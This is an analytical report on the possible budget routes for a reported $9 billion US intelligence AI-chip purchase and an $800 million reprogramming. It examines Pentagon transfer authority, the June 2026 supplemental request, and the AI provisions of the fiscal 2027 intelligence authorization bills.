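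Agencies respect the custom because they return to the same committees every year for money and for new transfer authority. The custom seems to apply to secret programs too. On the cover sheet for the classified Air Force program, an official crossed out the $111.5 million total and replaced it with $91.5 million. A note beside the change reads "SOURCE DENIED BY CONGRESS", and another indicates that the comptroller's office had adjusted the action to match "approved sources". The missing $20 million matches a cut that the Pentagon had proposed to a classified Air Force procurement program. Most likely, at least one committee refused to let the Pentagon take money from that program, and the Pentagon accepted the refusal even though the form was for an "internal" reprogramming and contained no request for approval.

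### When the Pentagon ignored a refusal

The clearest break with the custom came in 2019. President Trump had sought $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border, and Congress appropriated $1.375 billion for barriers. In March the Pentagon used section 8005 of that year's defense act to move $1 billion into its counter-drug account, which it could use for border fencing. It notified the committees but did not seek their approval in advance. The chairmen of the House Armed Services Committee and the House defense appropriations subcommittee wrote back to refuse approval. The Pentagon went ahead, and in May it moved another $1.5 billion.

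Environmental groups and several states sued. In June 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the transfers had broken the conditions in section 8005. The court found that the need for the wall was not unforeseen, and that Congress had denied the item by refusing the money the President wanted. The government had argued that "item" had a narrower meaning and referred to this particular counter-drug project, which Congress had never denied.

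The ruling did not stop the construction, because in July 2019 the Supreme Court had allowed the spending to continue during the lawsuit. The Court found that the government had sufficiently shown that the challengers had no right to sue over compliance with section 8005. In 2021, after President Biden halted the project, the Court set aside the appeals court's judgment without deciding who was right.

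The committees had warned that the Pentagon might lose its transfer authority, but this threat had little lasting effect. The limit in section 8005 rose from $4 billion in fiscal 2019 to $6 billion in the 2026 act.

The committees would have had even less help from the courts over the $800 million. Landowners and environmental groups could try to show that a border wall harmed them, but few people outside the government could learn which intelligence program had lost money to AI chips, much less prove that the loss had injured them. If officials had gone ahead over a committee's objection, lawmakers' main recourse would have been to cut the agencies' funds or transfer authority in a later bill. The dispute over the word "item" could also return if Congress granted only part of the $9 billion. The agencies might then claim that Congress had denied some of the money but not the purchase itself.

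### The route of the $800 million

How officials moved the $800 million is not public. The DNI's authority seems the best fit, because the NIP funds the CIA and most of the NSA, the likely recipients, and the sum is well below the $1.5 billion limit. Officials could also have redirected money within accounts, used MIP funds or drawn on the $156.2 billion that Congress gave the Pentagon through reconciliation in 2025. If they were assigning reconciliation money for the first time, they may have called that reprogramming without using any authority in the fiscal 2026 act.

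The public record of a change might not reveal its purpose. The Department of Defense's *Reprogramming and Transfer Action* (2026), a cover sheet dated July 17, records a secret change of $23.8 million under section 8089. Of that, $16.1 million moved from a research account to an operations account, and another $7.7 million moved from operations to procurement, where it would remain available for two years longer. The sheet describes the recipients only as classified programs. An official also marked "No" in the box for whether the action included a transfer, although the text below cites the DNI's transfer authority for the full amount. The Pentagon's forms can therefore be unreliable about whether a change is a transfer or a reprogramming.

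The July action also shows that officials could still use section 8089 after June 30. That deadline applies to requests for multiple reprogrammings, so officials who missed it could still have moved money for computing through a single action later in the summer.

OMB's published apportionments, the documents that release money to agencies, have a similar gap. OMB (2026) notes that one for defense-wide procurement, dated June 2, may have a classified attachment. A cover sheet for a sum near $800 million would be a stronger lead because it could identify the accounts and the legal authority. But if it resembled the July sheet, it would not show whether the money was for AI chips.

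## What the published budget figures show about the request

The $9 billion request is large even compared with the whole national intelligence budget. Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program (NIP) in fiscal 2026, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov's report on the official disclosure. On April 21, 2026, a month before the Times story, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a request of $81.9 billion for fiscal 2027. The $9 billion is roughly 11 percent of either figure, and the $800 million is about 1 percent. These shares assume that each sum covers one year and falls entirely within the NIP.

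### The intelligence totals

This table gives the published totals for both intelligence programs, in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | NIP requested | NIP appropriated | MIP requested | MIP appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 73.4 | 73.3 | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| 2026 | 81.9 | 78.1 | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| 2027 | 81.9 | not yet published | 50.0 | not yet published |

The Congressional Research Service primer on intelligence budgets gives the requests for 2025 and 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget* gives the appropriated MIP totals. The 2027 MIP figure is in the *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* from the Department of War, as the administration now also calls the Defense Department.

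In fiscal 2026 Congress gave the NIP $78.1 billion, $3.8 billion less than the President had requested, so it probably did not add $9 billion for chips. If the $78.1 billion included the chips, everything else in the NIP received only $69.1 billion, which is $12.8 billion below the request and $4.2 billion below the previous year's total. Congress can cut intelligence programs that deeply, but it would be odd to do so in the same year that it made an exception for chips.

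Similarly, without $9 billion for chips, the MIP's 2026 total would have been $21.9 billion, down from $27.8 billion the year before. Splitting the $9 billion between the two programs would make the drop in each smaller, but the rest of the two budgets combined would still have been $15.5 billion less than the administration had requested.

The wording of the 2026 disclosure is weak evidence for the same conclusion. ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) stated that the total for that year included supplemental funding. ExecutiveGov noticed that the 2026 release had no such statement. Congress may have added nothing to the NIP during the year, or ODNI may have just written a shorter release. The 2026 totals also don't rule out that Congress provided the $9 billion as fiscal 2027 money.

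These totals don't help trace the $800 million. If officials moved it from one NIP program to another, the NIP total would have stayed the same.

The 2027 requests are more useful, because the White House might already have included the chips in them. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2026 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2025) lists a 2026 request that matches the 2027 NIP request to the nearest $100 million. If the 2027 figure included $9 billion for chips, the White House had cut its request for the rest of the program to $72.9 billion, $5.2 billion less than Congress had just provided. More likely, the April request did not include the full purchase. The White House could have amended it later without publishing a new total.

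The MIP request, by contrast, rose by $16.4 billion from the previous year, more than enough to cover the chips. But the Pentagon's whole 2027 request was exceptionally large, at $1.45 trillion, so the MIP could have grown that much without any chip purchase. The MIP is also a less natural source of money for the CIA and the NSA, which depend mainly on the NIP. The increase shows little more than that the MIP request had room for the $9 billion.

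### The supplemental request of June 24

About a month after the Times story, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (2026) sent the Speaker of the House a letter requesting $87.6 billion in supplemental money for fiscal 2026, including a large classified sum. OMB's director, Russell Vought, wrote that most of the money would meet urgent needs related to Operation Epic Fury, the US war with Iran that began in February. The Congressional Research Service gives the total as $86.1 billion, but the items in OMB's table add up to $87.6 billion.

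The Defense Department's share was $67.1 billion. OMB divided it into ten lines, including $12.1 billion for "other classified programs" and $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without explaining any of them further. It gave more detail about civilian projects, specifying, for example, that $300 million for the General Services Administration would go to elevators and related work in more than 45 federal buildings.

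Breaking Defense's *White House sends $87.6B supplemental to Congress, with $67B for defense* (2026) noted that the request did not identify the weapons or capabilities the defense money would buy. A columnist for The Cipher Brief (2026) relayed a complaint from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, that Vought had justified $15.6 billion with only the labels "Administration priorities", "Readiness" and "Classified Programs". Those three lines add up to $15.0 billion, but the complaint is otherwise fair.

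Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Senate Appropriations Committee a second breakdown on July 21, in the Department of War's *FY26 Supplemental Written Statement* (2026). He grouped the money differently and did not explain how his groups related to OMB's lines, but the amounts match closely enough to reconstruct the connection. The third column of the table below is inferred from the amounts and descriptions. All figures are in billions of dollars.

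| OMB's line | Amount | Probable match in Hegseth's breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | 21.0 | Munitions (21.0) |
| Operational costs | 17.3 | Core operations (15.1), lost or damaged equipment (2.0), a hub on Diego Garcia (0.2) |
| Other classified programs | 12.1 | Operational and security support (13.3, together with administration priorities) |
| Administration priorities | 1.2 | Operational and security support |
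| Cybersecurity and autonomy | 5.1 | "Digital and battlefield dominance" (11.6, together with the space and drone lines) |
| Airborne target tracking and space data network | 4.0 | "Digital and battlefield dominance" |
| Drones | 2.4 | "Digital and battlefield dominance" |
| Readiness | 1.7 | Growth in military personnel (1.7) |
| Fuel costs | 1.5 | Fuel (1.5) |
| National Guard support | 0.8 | National Guard support (0.8) |

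Munitions, operational costs, readiness, fuel and the National Guard each have an obvious counterpart. That leaves five of OMB's lines, worth $24.8 billion, to match with two of Hegseth's groups, worth $24.9 billion. Classified programs and administration priorities add up to $13.3 billion, which matches one group exactly. The cyber, space and drone lines add up to $11.5 billion, which is within rounding of the other group's $11.6 billion. Any other way of dividing the five lines between the two groups is off by at least half a billion dollars.

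Hegseth's descriptions support this match. He listed drones, space-based target tracking, satellite networks, joint cyber defenses and "advanced computing" in the $11.6 billion group. In June, DefenseScoop's *Trump's budget supplemental would secure billions for munitions, emerging defense tech* (2026) had already grouped the cyber, space and drone lines together as emerging technology without a direct link to the war.

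The $800 million that OMB requested for the National Guard is the same amount as the reprogramming in the Times story, but there is no sign of a connection, since the Guard request was for new money.

### Which line could hold the $9 billion

Only three of the ten defense lines are larger than $9 billion: munitions, operational costs and the classified line. The stated purposes of the first two leave little room for AI chips. So if the whole $9 billion is in the defense request as a single item, it must be in the classified line. It would take up about three quarters of that line and leave $3.1 billion for every other classified program.

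This is an inference from the size and labels of the budget lines. It does not show that the $9 billion was ever in the supplemental.

The $11.6 billion group that includes Hegseth's "advanced computing" cannot cover the full $9 billion purchase, although the phrase looks like a more direct clue. Subtracting the money for drones and space systems leaves only about $5.2 billion, which also has to pay for cyber defenses. The group could contain part of the $9 billion, or a separate purchase of computers for the military.

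The classified line seems to contain more than war costs. In *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026), two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concluded that the line was far larger than wartime operations would require. They assumed that $1 billion of it was for the intelligence agencies' part in the war and assigned the remaining $11.1 billion to classified acquisition programs and to intelligence activities not directly linked to the war.

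If the CSIS analysts were right, there was room for the chips, though they did not mention AI chips. They acknowledged that dividing up the money involved guesswork. They drew on earlier war requests and adjusted their figures so that the Pentagon's war costs would match the $30 billion figure that Vought had given Congress.

OMB also asked for small classified sums for other departments:

- $95.5 million for Energy
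- $40.3 million for the FBI
- $36.2 million for the Treasury
- $21 million for State
- $13.1 million for Homeland Security.

Together these sums come to about $206 million, too little to include the $9 billion. Each recipient belongs to the intelligence community or has an office that does, and OMB described the sums for the Treasury, State and Homeland Security as part of "a classified request". That wording suggests a single secret request covering several intelligence agencies. Most intelligence money is in the defense budget, so the largest share of such a request would probably be in the Pentagon's classified line. The request could still have been for something other than chips.

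The timing also suggests that the request may have been added to a supplemental. In late April, Jules Hurst, then the acting Pentagon comptroller, told lawmakers that the department would prepare a supplemental through the White House. One was therefore already planned when officials spoke to the Times in May, and anyone with an expensive secret request would have had good reason to include it.

### Reasons to doubt the match

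Hegseth wrote that the $13.3 billion group would help the joint force "deploy and sustain its combat power". His examples were classified force protection and support in the Washington area for JIATF-401, the military's counter-drone task force. He did not mention AI, computing or intelligence in describing the group. If the chips were in it, they would make up about two thirds of the total, and his description would have omitted the largest item. He might well have done that on purpose, since the request was secret and his statement was public. Elsewhere in the statement, he argued that adversaries would outpace the United States without more investment in "tech, computing, AI, and space".

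A more serious difficulty is that the administration had other places to put the money. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview*, published in April 2026, the Pentagon asked for $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", part of the $350 billion in defense money that the administration hoped to get through reconciliation. The Pentagon complained that the military was buying disconnected clusters of AI chips ad hoc, and it proposed "Joint and Interagency AI investment" instead. The plan included government-owned infrastructure, some facilities that contractors would own and run, and regional computing centers in the United States and abroad.

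The word "interagency" could include the CIA, and $9 billion would be about a fifth of the total. A separate purchase for the intelligence agencies would also fit poorly with the Pentagon's argument for buying in bulk. But the Pentagon had published this plan a month before the Times story, and officials described the $9 billion request as secret. The $9 billion could still be a classified part of the larger plan, though the published overview does not indicate one.

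Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, reported that the Pentagon also requested $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing for fiscal 2027. That request may overlap with the $46.0 billion. The April overview also listed $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", with details available only at a higher classification, but that amount is too small to include the $9 billion.

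The regular budget also has plenty of room for secret purchases. The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025) lists $43.9 billion for classified research programs, about a quarter of the Pentagon's research request that year. That figure excludes classified procurement and operations. If the White House had spread $9 billion over several such accounts or several years, nobody could find it by looking for one large line.

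Reporting on the supplemental does not settle the question. Breaking Defense and DefenseScoop both listed the classified line without connecting it to the chips. Lackey (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the supplemental had no dedicated money for AI software and that the cybersecurity and autonomy line came closest. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and he acknowledged its commercial interest. He was writing about software for military commands, so his argument has little bearing on secret chip purchases.

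If the request was in the supplemental, the classified line is the most likely place for it. It is much less certain that the request was in the supplemental. The timing and the size of the line suggest that it was, but it could plausibly have been in the regular 2027 budget or the reconciliation request instead.

### Why Congress had to "deem" the money authorized

A second list attached to OMB's letter sets out changes in law that the administration wanted along with the money. One entry under defense reads, "Authorization is necessary to provide funding for intelligence related activities." Hegseth's statement contains the proposed wording, under which Congress would deem any money in the bill for intelligence or intelligence-related activities specifically authorized for the purposes of section 504(a)(1) of the National Security Act.

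The clause was necessary because section 504 generally requires Congress to authorize intelligence money as well as appropriate it. Congress had already passed its intelligence authorization for fiscal 2026, so that act's schedule of amounts would not have included new money requested in June. The similar sentence in the regular 2026 defense act covers only money from that act. Without a new clause or a separate authorization, the agencies could have received money they could not legally spend.

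The clause is good evidence that the supplemental contained some intelligence money, since OMB would otherwise have had no reason to ask for the clause. It is much weaker evidence that any of that money was for chips, because money for the intelligence agencies' wartime activities would have required the same wording.

The clause would also have affected who decided on the purchase, because it would have let Congress authorize and fund the chips in one appropriations bill, without waiting for the intelligence committees to produce an authorization act.

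Hegseth also asked for authority to transfer another $6 billion, mainly so that the department could move money among munitions programs as it awarded contracts. His statement calls this both "transfer authority" and "reprogramming authority" in consecutive sentences, so even the Pentagon was using the two terms loosely.

### Possible overlap with the 2027 budget

By late June, Congress had a supplemental request for fiscal 2026 and a much larger budget request for fiscal 2027, and the same purchase could have been in both. The Congressional Research Service concluded that OMB's letter and its two lists were not detailed enough to show whether any of the money duplicated the 2027 request. It suggested that Congress check for overlap in areas such as munitions and the defense industrial base, and ask the administration for more information. Several House appropriators reportedly asked for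 more details at a closed hearing on July 1.

Some programs appeared in both the supplemental and the Pentagon's 2027 reconciliation request. The supplemental included $4 billion for tracking aircraft from space and for a military data network in orbit. The reconciliation request included $7.7 billion to expand the tracking system worldwide and $3.1 billion for the network. These could be successive stages of the same work, so the overlap does not prove that the Pentagon was asking for the same money twice.

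The munitions figures are more suspicious. The reconciliation request included $19.6 billion for "FY 2026 Procurement Disconnects", the Pentagon's term for the extra cost of speeding up production of 12 critical munitions. The supplemental then asked for $21 billion for munitions in fiscal 2026. The administration may have moved much of this cost to the supplemental when it needed the money sooner. It could also have moved part of the $46.0 billion for AI computing into the supplemental's classified line, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

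Hegseth did not make clear how the two requests were related. He told senators in his written statement that the supplemental was not a substitute for the full 2027 budget. But at the same hearing he said the Pentagon needed the $67.1 billion to reach its $1.5 trillion total for 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators Press On Supplemental's Requests Beyond Iran Scope*. If he was counting the supplemental toward that total, lawmakers would have needed to know which 2027 items it was meant to replace.

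Congress could fund the same AI computing capacity twice, or it could cut one request because it believed the other would cover that capacity. Lawmakers with access to the classified justifications could compare the two requests, but the public cannot, because OMB did not publish a list of what the $12.1 billion would buy.

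## What the intelligence committees did about AI computing

Members of the two intelligence committees could read the classified justifications, and each committee approved an authorization bill for fiscal 2027 within about two months of the Times story. Both bills deal with AI at some length, but neither gives a public amount for AI computing. Because they are authorization bills and don't appropriate money, neither could have supplied the $9 billion by itself. No member of either committee seems to have commented publicly on the $9 billion or the $800 million.

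### The Senate bill

The Senate committee approved its bill, S. 4615, by 14 votes to 3. In a press release dated May 21, the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) said the vote took place that day. The committee's later report gives May 20, which is also the date on the bill. Either way, the vote came before the Times published its story on May 22.

The timing limits what we can infer from the bill about the $9 billion. The senators worked from the budget request the administration published in April. After the vote, they let their staff make only technical and conforming changes to the bill and its classified annex. If the White House sent the chip request to Congress after May 20, the annex probably did not cover it. If the request was already in the April budget, or if officials had told the committee it was coming, the annex could have included the full amount. The committee also adopted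 22 amendments by a single voice vote and did not publish a list of them.

Eleven sections of the bill concern AI. In its report, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes what they would do:

- The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would run a three-year pilot program to share intelligence about threats with developers of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It would also give outside researchers a test-bed for security work, including tests of models before their release.
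- The DNI would review how the agencies use AI in lethal targeting and require labels on AI output that informs it.
- The DNI would tell the intelligence committees about any novel use of AI before an agency deployed it, and would issue guidance on agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence.
- The agencies' research arm would study how their use of AI could accidentally escalate a conflict, and how their systems might interact with an adversary's.
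- The NSA's director would evaluate whether the government's process for handling newly found software flaws works for flaws in AI.
- The agencies could not use models that had generated child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images of adults, unless the agency added safeguards or the provider fixed the problem.

These provisions mostly govern how the agencies use AI. The research test-bed would need some computing capacity, but nothing in the report suggests a purchase anywhere near $9 billion.

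Chips come up only in the remaining provision, on exports. The DNI would have to assess the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of AI technology, which the committee defined to include advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The senators were worried that adversaries would obtain American chips, which is a different problem from a chip shortage at the CIA or the NSA.

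The committee also told counterintelligence officials to share threat information with AI companies, including the firms that supply their infrastructure. It listed "training or inference computing environments", the systems on which companies build and run models, among the things to protect. This provision too concerns the security of commercial computing and does not provide computing for the agencies.

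A separate section would bar every intelligence agency from buying certain information and communications technology made in China, Hong Kong or Macau without first completing a security assessment. Depending on how officials applied it, the rule could indirectly affect a chip purchase by covering some of the servers or networking equipment in a new data center.

The report does not discuss buying chips, expanding classified cloud services or reprogramming money for either. Budget secrecy does not fully explain the omission, because the committee commented publicly on funding for other programs. It complained about low spending on commercial satellite imagery and asked the DNI for a year-by-year estimate of the cost of improving intelligence on China's activities between the Earth and the Moon. The committee published no similar complaint or request about AI computing, though it may have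 put one in the annex.

The bill's public amounts also do not show how much would go to AI computing. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence authorized $568 million for the DNI's Intelligence Community Management Account, plus further secret amounts, and $514 million for CIA pensions. The committee considered it impractical to estimate the cost of the classified activities and asked the Congressional Budget Office to estimate only the cost of the unclassified provisions.

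### The House bill

Rick Crawford, the House committee's chairman, introduced H.R. 9624 on July 9. The committee approved an amended version by voice vote on July 20, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. By then the Times story was two months old and the White House had sent its supplemental request, so House members could have responded to both. But Crawford described the bill as acting on the President's requests for fiscal 2027. That description would not cover the $9 billion if it was in the supplemental, which was for fiscal 2026.

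In its summary, the House Intelligence Committee promised more emphasis on AI, partly by "significantly increasing funding" for "expanded access and use of frontier AI models" in intelligence and cyber work. This was the closest either committee came to announcing money for AI. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reported that the unclassified text had no further details about the funding.

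The bill would also create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, who would advise the DNI and lead a common strategy for adopting AI. Avril Haines, the DNI under President Biden, had designated such an officer, but Federal News Network noted that no law established the job and that it was unclear whether anyone still held it. The Senate bill would require the officer to review AI policies.

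Another House provision could limit where the agencies get computing capacity. It would bar NIP money from going to the national laboratories unless they denied entry to people from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Some of those laboratories run the government's largest supercomputers. The committee described the measure as protection against foreign spying and did not mention any effect on computing.

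### What access to models has to do with chips

To use a frontier model on secret material, an agency needs both the developer's permission and suitable chips on a classified network. The NSA had neither for the newest versions of ChatGPT.

An installed model uses computing capacity every time it answers a question or works through a batch of intercepted messages, so "expanded access and use" would require more chips unless the agencies had some to spare. Money for models could also pay for hardware indirectly, because the price of using a model through a cloud company may include the chips that run it.

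Some of the House committee's increase may therefore plausibly have been for computing. But the money could also have paid for licenses, security testing, training for analysts, or engineers to adapt the models to intelligence work, none of which requires the government to buy a chip or build a data center.

The committee's phrase is also too vague to show that the committee had authorized the $9 billion. If the agencies had been spending $100 million a year on frontier models, for example, another $100 million would double that spending, which would be a significant increase but only about 1 percent of the $9 billion. The summary does not specify whether the increase was over the previous year's spending or over the President's request. If it was over the request, the committee was adding money of its own, and the phrase would not describe the White House's proposal.

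The Senate committee's press release is weak evidence against reading too much into the House summary. In it, the committee promised "additional resources" for recruiting intelligence officers and expanding foreign collection, but described the AI provisions only as oversight, governance and testing. The senators might have hinted at a $9 billion chip purchase if they had just authorized one, but they could also have kept quiet because the request was secret.

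Even a specific House provision might not have become law. In 2025 the House committee included major reforms to open-source intelligence, which draws on public and commercially available information, in its bill, but negotiators left them out of the final act.

### What members said about AI

Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House committee, made the strongest public case for giving the agencies advanced AI. He told a Politico conference in May, before the Times story, that "it would be insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access to AI models*.

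Himes was talking about early access to models. The administration was debating whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should evaluate new models, and Himes wanted both to have a role. According to Defense One's sources, the NSA was already testing Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from full public release because of its cyber abilities.

Himes was worried about a legal dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused certain demands, and Anthropic had challenged the decision. Himes did not think the dispute had set the agencies back in the near term, but he warned that a long one could become a "massive liability" for national security. More chips would not have solved that problem. His remarks suggest he might have been sympathetic to the $9 billion request, but he did not endorse it.

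Crawford said the House bill had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". In his opening statement to the committee, he discussed the agencies' accountability and did not mention AI or chips. He argued that Congress had to support aggressive operations against foreign threats and also correct abuses, and he said the committee could not be a "rubber stamp".

Mark Warner of Virginia, the Senate committee's vice chairman and senior Democrat, said the bill enhanced "support to and oversight of" the agencies' use of AI. He wanted the technology to protect the country without creating unexpected vulnerabilities. "Support" could include money for computing, but Warner did not specify any.

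Tom Cotton of Arkansas, the Republican chairman, did not mention AI in the same press release. He emphasized the ban on purchases from adversaries such as China, a review of real estate deals near intelligence sites, and a return to secretly collecting foreign intelligence. He and four Republican colleagues added their views to the committee's report, but wrote about domestic intelligence work and cooperation with Israel.

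Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, came closest to discussing chips. In the report he welcomed measures he had championed against the spread of AI technology to adversaries, including the review of chip exports.

Cotton's and Warner's statements in the press release came out a day before the Times article, so they could not have been responding to it. The House statements in July and the views that senators published with their report in August could have responded, but none of them mentioned either sum. Members generally cannot confirm or discuss classified requests in public, so their silence does not show that they opposed the spending or had not heard of it. It does leave the Times's unnamed officials as the only source for the claim that lawmakers feared the agencies were falling behind.

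### Why Wyden voted no

Ron Wyden of Oregon, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Jon Ossoff of Georgia, all Democrats, cast the three votes against the Senate bill. Wyden called it a "dramatic retreat for congressional oversight" in a statement published by Gorge News Center. The bill would end Senate confirmation for the CIA's general counsel, the DNI's general counsel and the heads of two intelligence centers. He also objected that it left out whistleblower protections and a ban on hiring contractors that sell intelligence officers' location data. His amendments on both subjects each failed 9 to 8, along party lines.

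Wyden did not mention AI chips, but another of his complaints matters for any secret purchase. Cotton ruled that Wyden's two amendments to the classified annex had missed the committee's deadline. Wyden appealed, and the Republicans set the appeal aside by a vote of 9 to 8. Wyden wrote that he had submitted the amendments five days before the meeting, and that in more than 25 years on the committee he could not recall it ever refusing to consider a change to the annex.

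Heinrich and Wyden said in a short joint statement that they had voted no because the committee had denied debate on certain classified activities. They also objected to the activities themselves and to the support for them in the annex. Nothing they published suggests that they meant AI computing. Wyden referred to "troubling intelligence activities", which sounds more like operations than equipment.

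The dispute shows how much power the majority has over secret spending. A committee member who wanted to cut the chip money would have to propose an amendment in a closed meeting, and the chairman and his party could block a vote on it. The public might never learn what the amendment was about.

### The David Rush case and secret budgets

The House bill would prohibit the agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees. The House committee justified the ban and other measures against waste and fraud by citing the case of David Rush, a senior CIA official who had worked in the directorate that develops the agency's spying technology. Investigators arrested him in May 2026 after finding about 300 gold bars in his Virginia home. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud on October 6, more than two months after the committee approved its bill, and a judge is due to sentence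 him on January 28, 2027.

Rush invented a "sensitive government activity" to obtain gold worth more than $40 million, according to a court filing described in the Los Angeles Times' *Former CIA official accused of stealing $40M in gold bars pleads guilty* (2026). He invented another program, which he described as highly classified, to justify buying luxury property in Florida, and falsely claimed that high-ranking officials had authorized it.

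He directed someone else to transfer about $145 million to a holding company he had arranged to set up, and the company bought four properties. Boston 25 News' *Former CIA official pleads guilty in case involving $40M in gold bars* reported that the money came from a government contractor that expected the government to reimburse it. The Justice Department put the government's total losses at about $194 million, equal to nearly a quarter of the $800 million reprogramming.

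The proposed ban might not have stopped Rush, because it would apply to information that an agency hides from Congress, and he deceived his own colleagues and the contractors. The CIA found evidence of his crimes in an internal investigation and referred the case to the FBI.

Another part of the House bill might have helped more. It would require agency leaders to give Congress a complete and accurate cost for every program, project and activity in the NIP. A fictitious program would have no entry in the justification books, so spending on it would be easier to notice. But the requirement would help only if the agency's accounts recorded the spending correctly, and a payment by a contractor might not appear in them until the contractor sought reimbursement.

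Committee members found problems well beyond one official. According to the bill, the agencies do not document a "significant" amount of intelligence funding in their budget justifications or report on it adequately during the year. Agencies have had to produce audited financial statements since 2014, but according to the bill only one has received a clean audit. The bill would make them modernize their business systems to track money better. It would also give the intelligence agencies' inspector general law enforcement powers, which Crawford had sought with Senator Chuck Grassley.

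There is no sign of fraud in either sum. But reprogrammed money is hard to oversee when records are poor, because the original budget justification describes its old purpose. The committees would depend on the agencies' notice of the change and on later spending reports to learn what the $800 million bought. The $9 billion would be even harder to track if, as the Times expected, cloud companies built the data centers, because much of the spending would then pass through contractors on classified work.

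The Senate committee focused on protecting budget information from outsiders. Its bill would require the executive branch to use secure systems when it spends NIP money, manages its accounts and sends budget materials to Congress. That could make it safer for agencies to give the committees detailed figures, but it would not require them to.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill appears to have reached a floor vote. S. 4615 has been on the Senate's calendar since May 20, and the committee filed its report on August 5. The last recorded action on H.R. 9624 is the House committee's vote on July 20. In early November, ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* still described H.R. 9624 only as approved by the committee.

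The bills could become law without separate votes. Congress passed the previous year's version as Division F of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the annual defense policy act. Before Congress could do that again, the two intelligence committees would have to agree on a single text and classified schedule. The House committee's extra money for AI models could grow, shrink or disappear in those talks, and the public text might not show which.

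The defense policy bill was unfinished in mid-November. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, expected Congress to settle it at about the same time as the defense spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine: NDAA Conference, DoD Approps Heading For Resolution On Similar Timeline*. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described both bills as facing an uncertain future after Democrats won control of the next House and Senate.

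The two intelligence bills will expire if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then take control of both committees from Republicans and would have to start again with new bills. The agencies could still spend intelligence money in the meantime if Congress passed a defense appropriations act with the usual sentence deeming that money authorized.

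## What happened to the funding bills from June to December 2026

No public document shows the $9 billion in any bill that Congress considered after the Times story. The money could have gone into the regular defense appropriations bill for fiscal 2027, the supplemental that the White House requested in June, a reconciliation bill or a continuing resolution, which is a stopgap law that keeps agencies running when the regular bills are late. Of these, only a continuing resolution had become law by December 5, 2026, and continuing resolutions normally exclude new programs, so the agencies had most likely not received the money more than six months after the White House approved the request.

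| Bill | Furthest point by December 5 |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2027 defense appropriations, House version | The House passed it on July 22 |
| Fiscal 2027 defense appropriations, Senate version | The Senate Appropriations Committee published a draft on November 16 |
| Fiscal 2026 supplemental | Neither chamber had passed it, and negotiators were discussing parts of it |
| Reconciliation for the Iran war | The House adopted a budget blueprint on July 22 |
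| Stopgap | The President signed it on September 2, and it was due to expire after December 11 |

### The House defense bill

House appropriators published their fiscal 2027 defense bill on June 10, less than three weeks after the Times story. The full committee approved it later that month in a 34–27 party-line vote, according to MeriTalk, a government technology trade site. The committee could have funded the chips in the bill's classified annex if they were in the President's regular budget, or if the White House had amended the budget by then to add them.

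The House Appropriations Committee's public summary, *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), covers $1.072 trillion in seven pages and mentions AI twice, neither time with a dollar figure. One mention is a promise to advance President Trump's executive order on AI innovation and security, and the other lists applied AI among six technology areas that would receive "maximum support". The summary itemizes sums as small as $5 million but omits the whole National Intelligence Program, so the absence of a chip purchase from the summary is not evidence that the bill doesn't fund one.

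The bill's text shows how Congress can fund secret purchases in a public law. The House Appropriations Committee set aside $3.2 million and $28.5 million within one large operations account for "certain classified activities". The Pentagon could move the larger sum to research or other operations accounts and spend it without a time limit. It could also exceed the usual price ceiling on equipment bought with operations money, which would help it buy something like a server. But the two sums together are less than half a percent of the $9 billion request.

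The House bill had one public dollar figure tied to AI, and it was a cut. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Defense Bill Summary* objected that the bill would let Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut $1 billion across the department on the assumption that AI tools would save that much.

### How lawmakers received the supplemental

The White House sent its $87.6 billion supplemental request to Congress on June 24. Most of the money was for the Defense Department, including the $12.1 billion classified line that could have included money for the chips. Lawmakers' reactions to the request focused mainly on the war with Iran.

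Tom Cole of Oklahoma, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, and Ken Calvert, who chairs its defense subcommittee, supported the request in a joint statement. They said it reflected the need to maintain the country's defense strength. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged Congress to pass it quickly. DefenseScoop quoted him as saying the money would pay for training, military salaries, munitions and drones. He did not mention classified programs or computing in those remarks.

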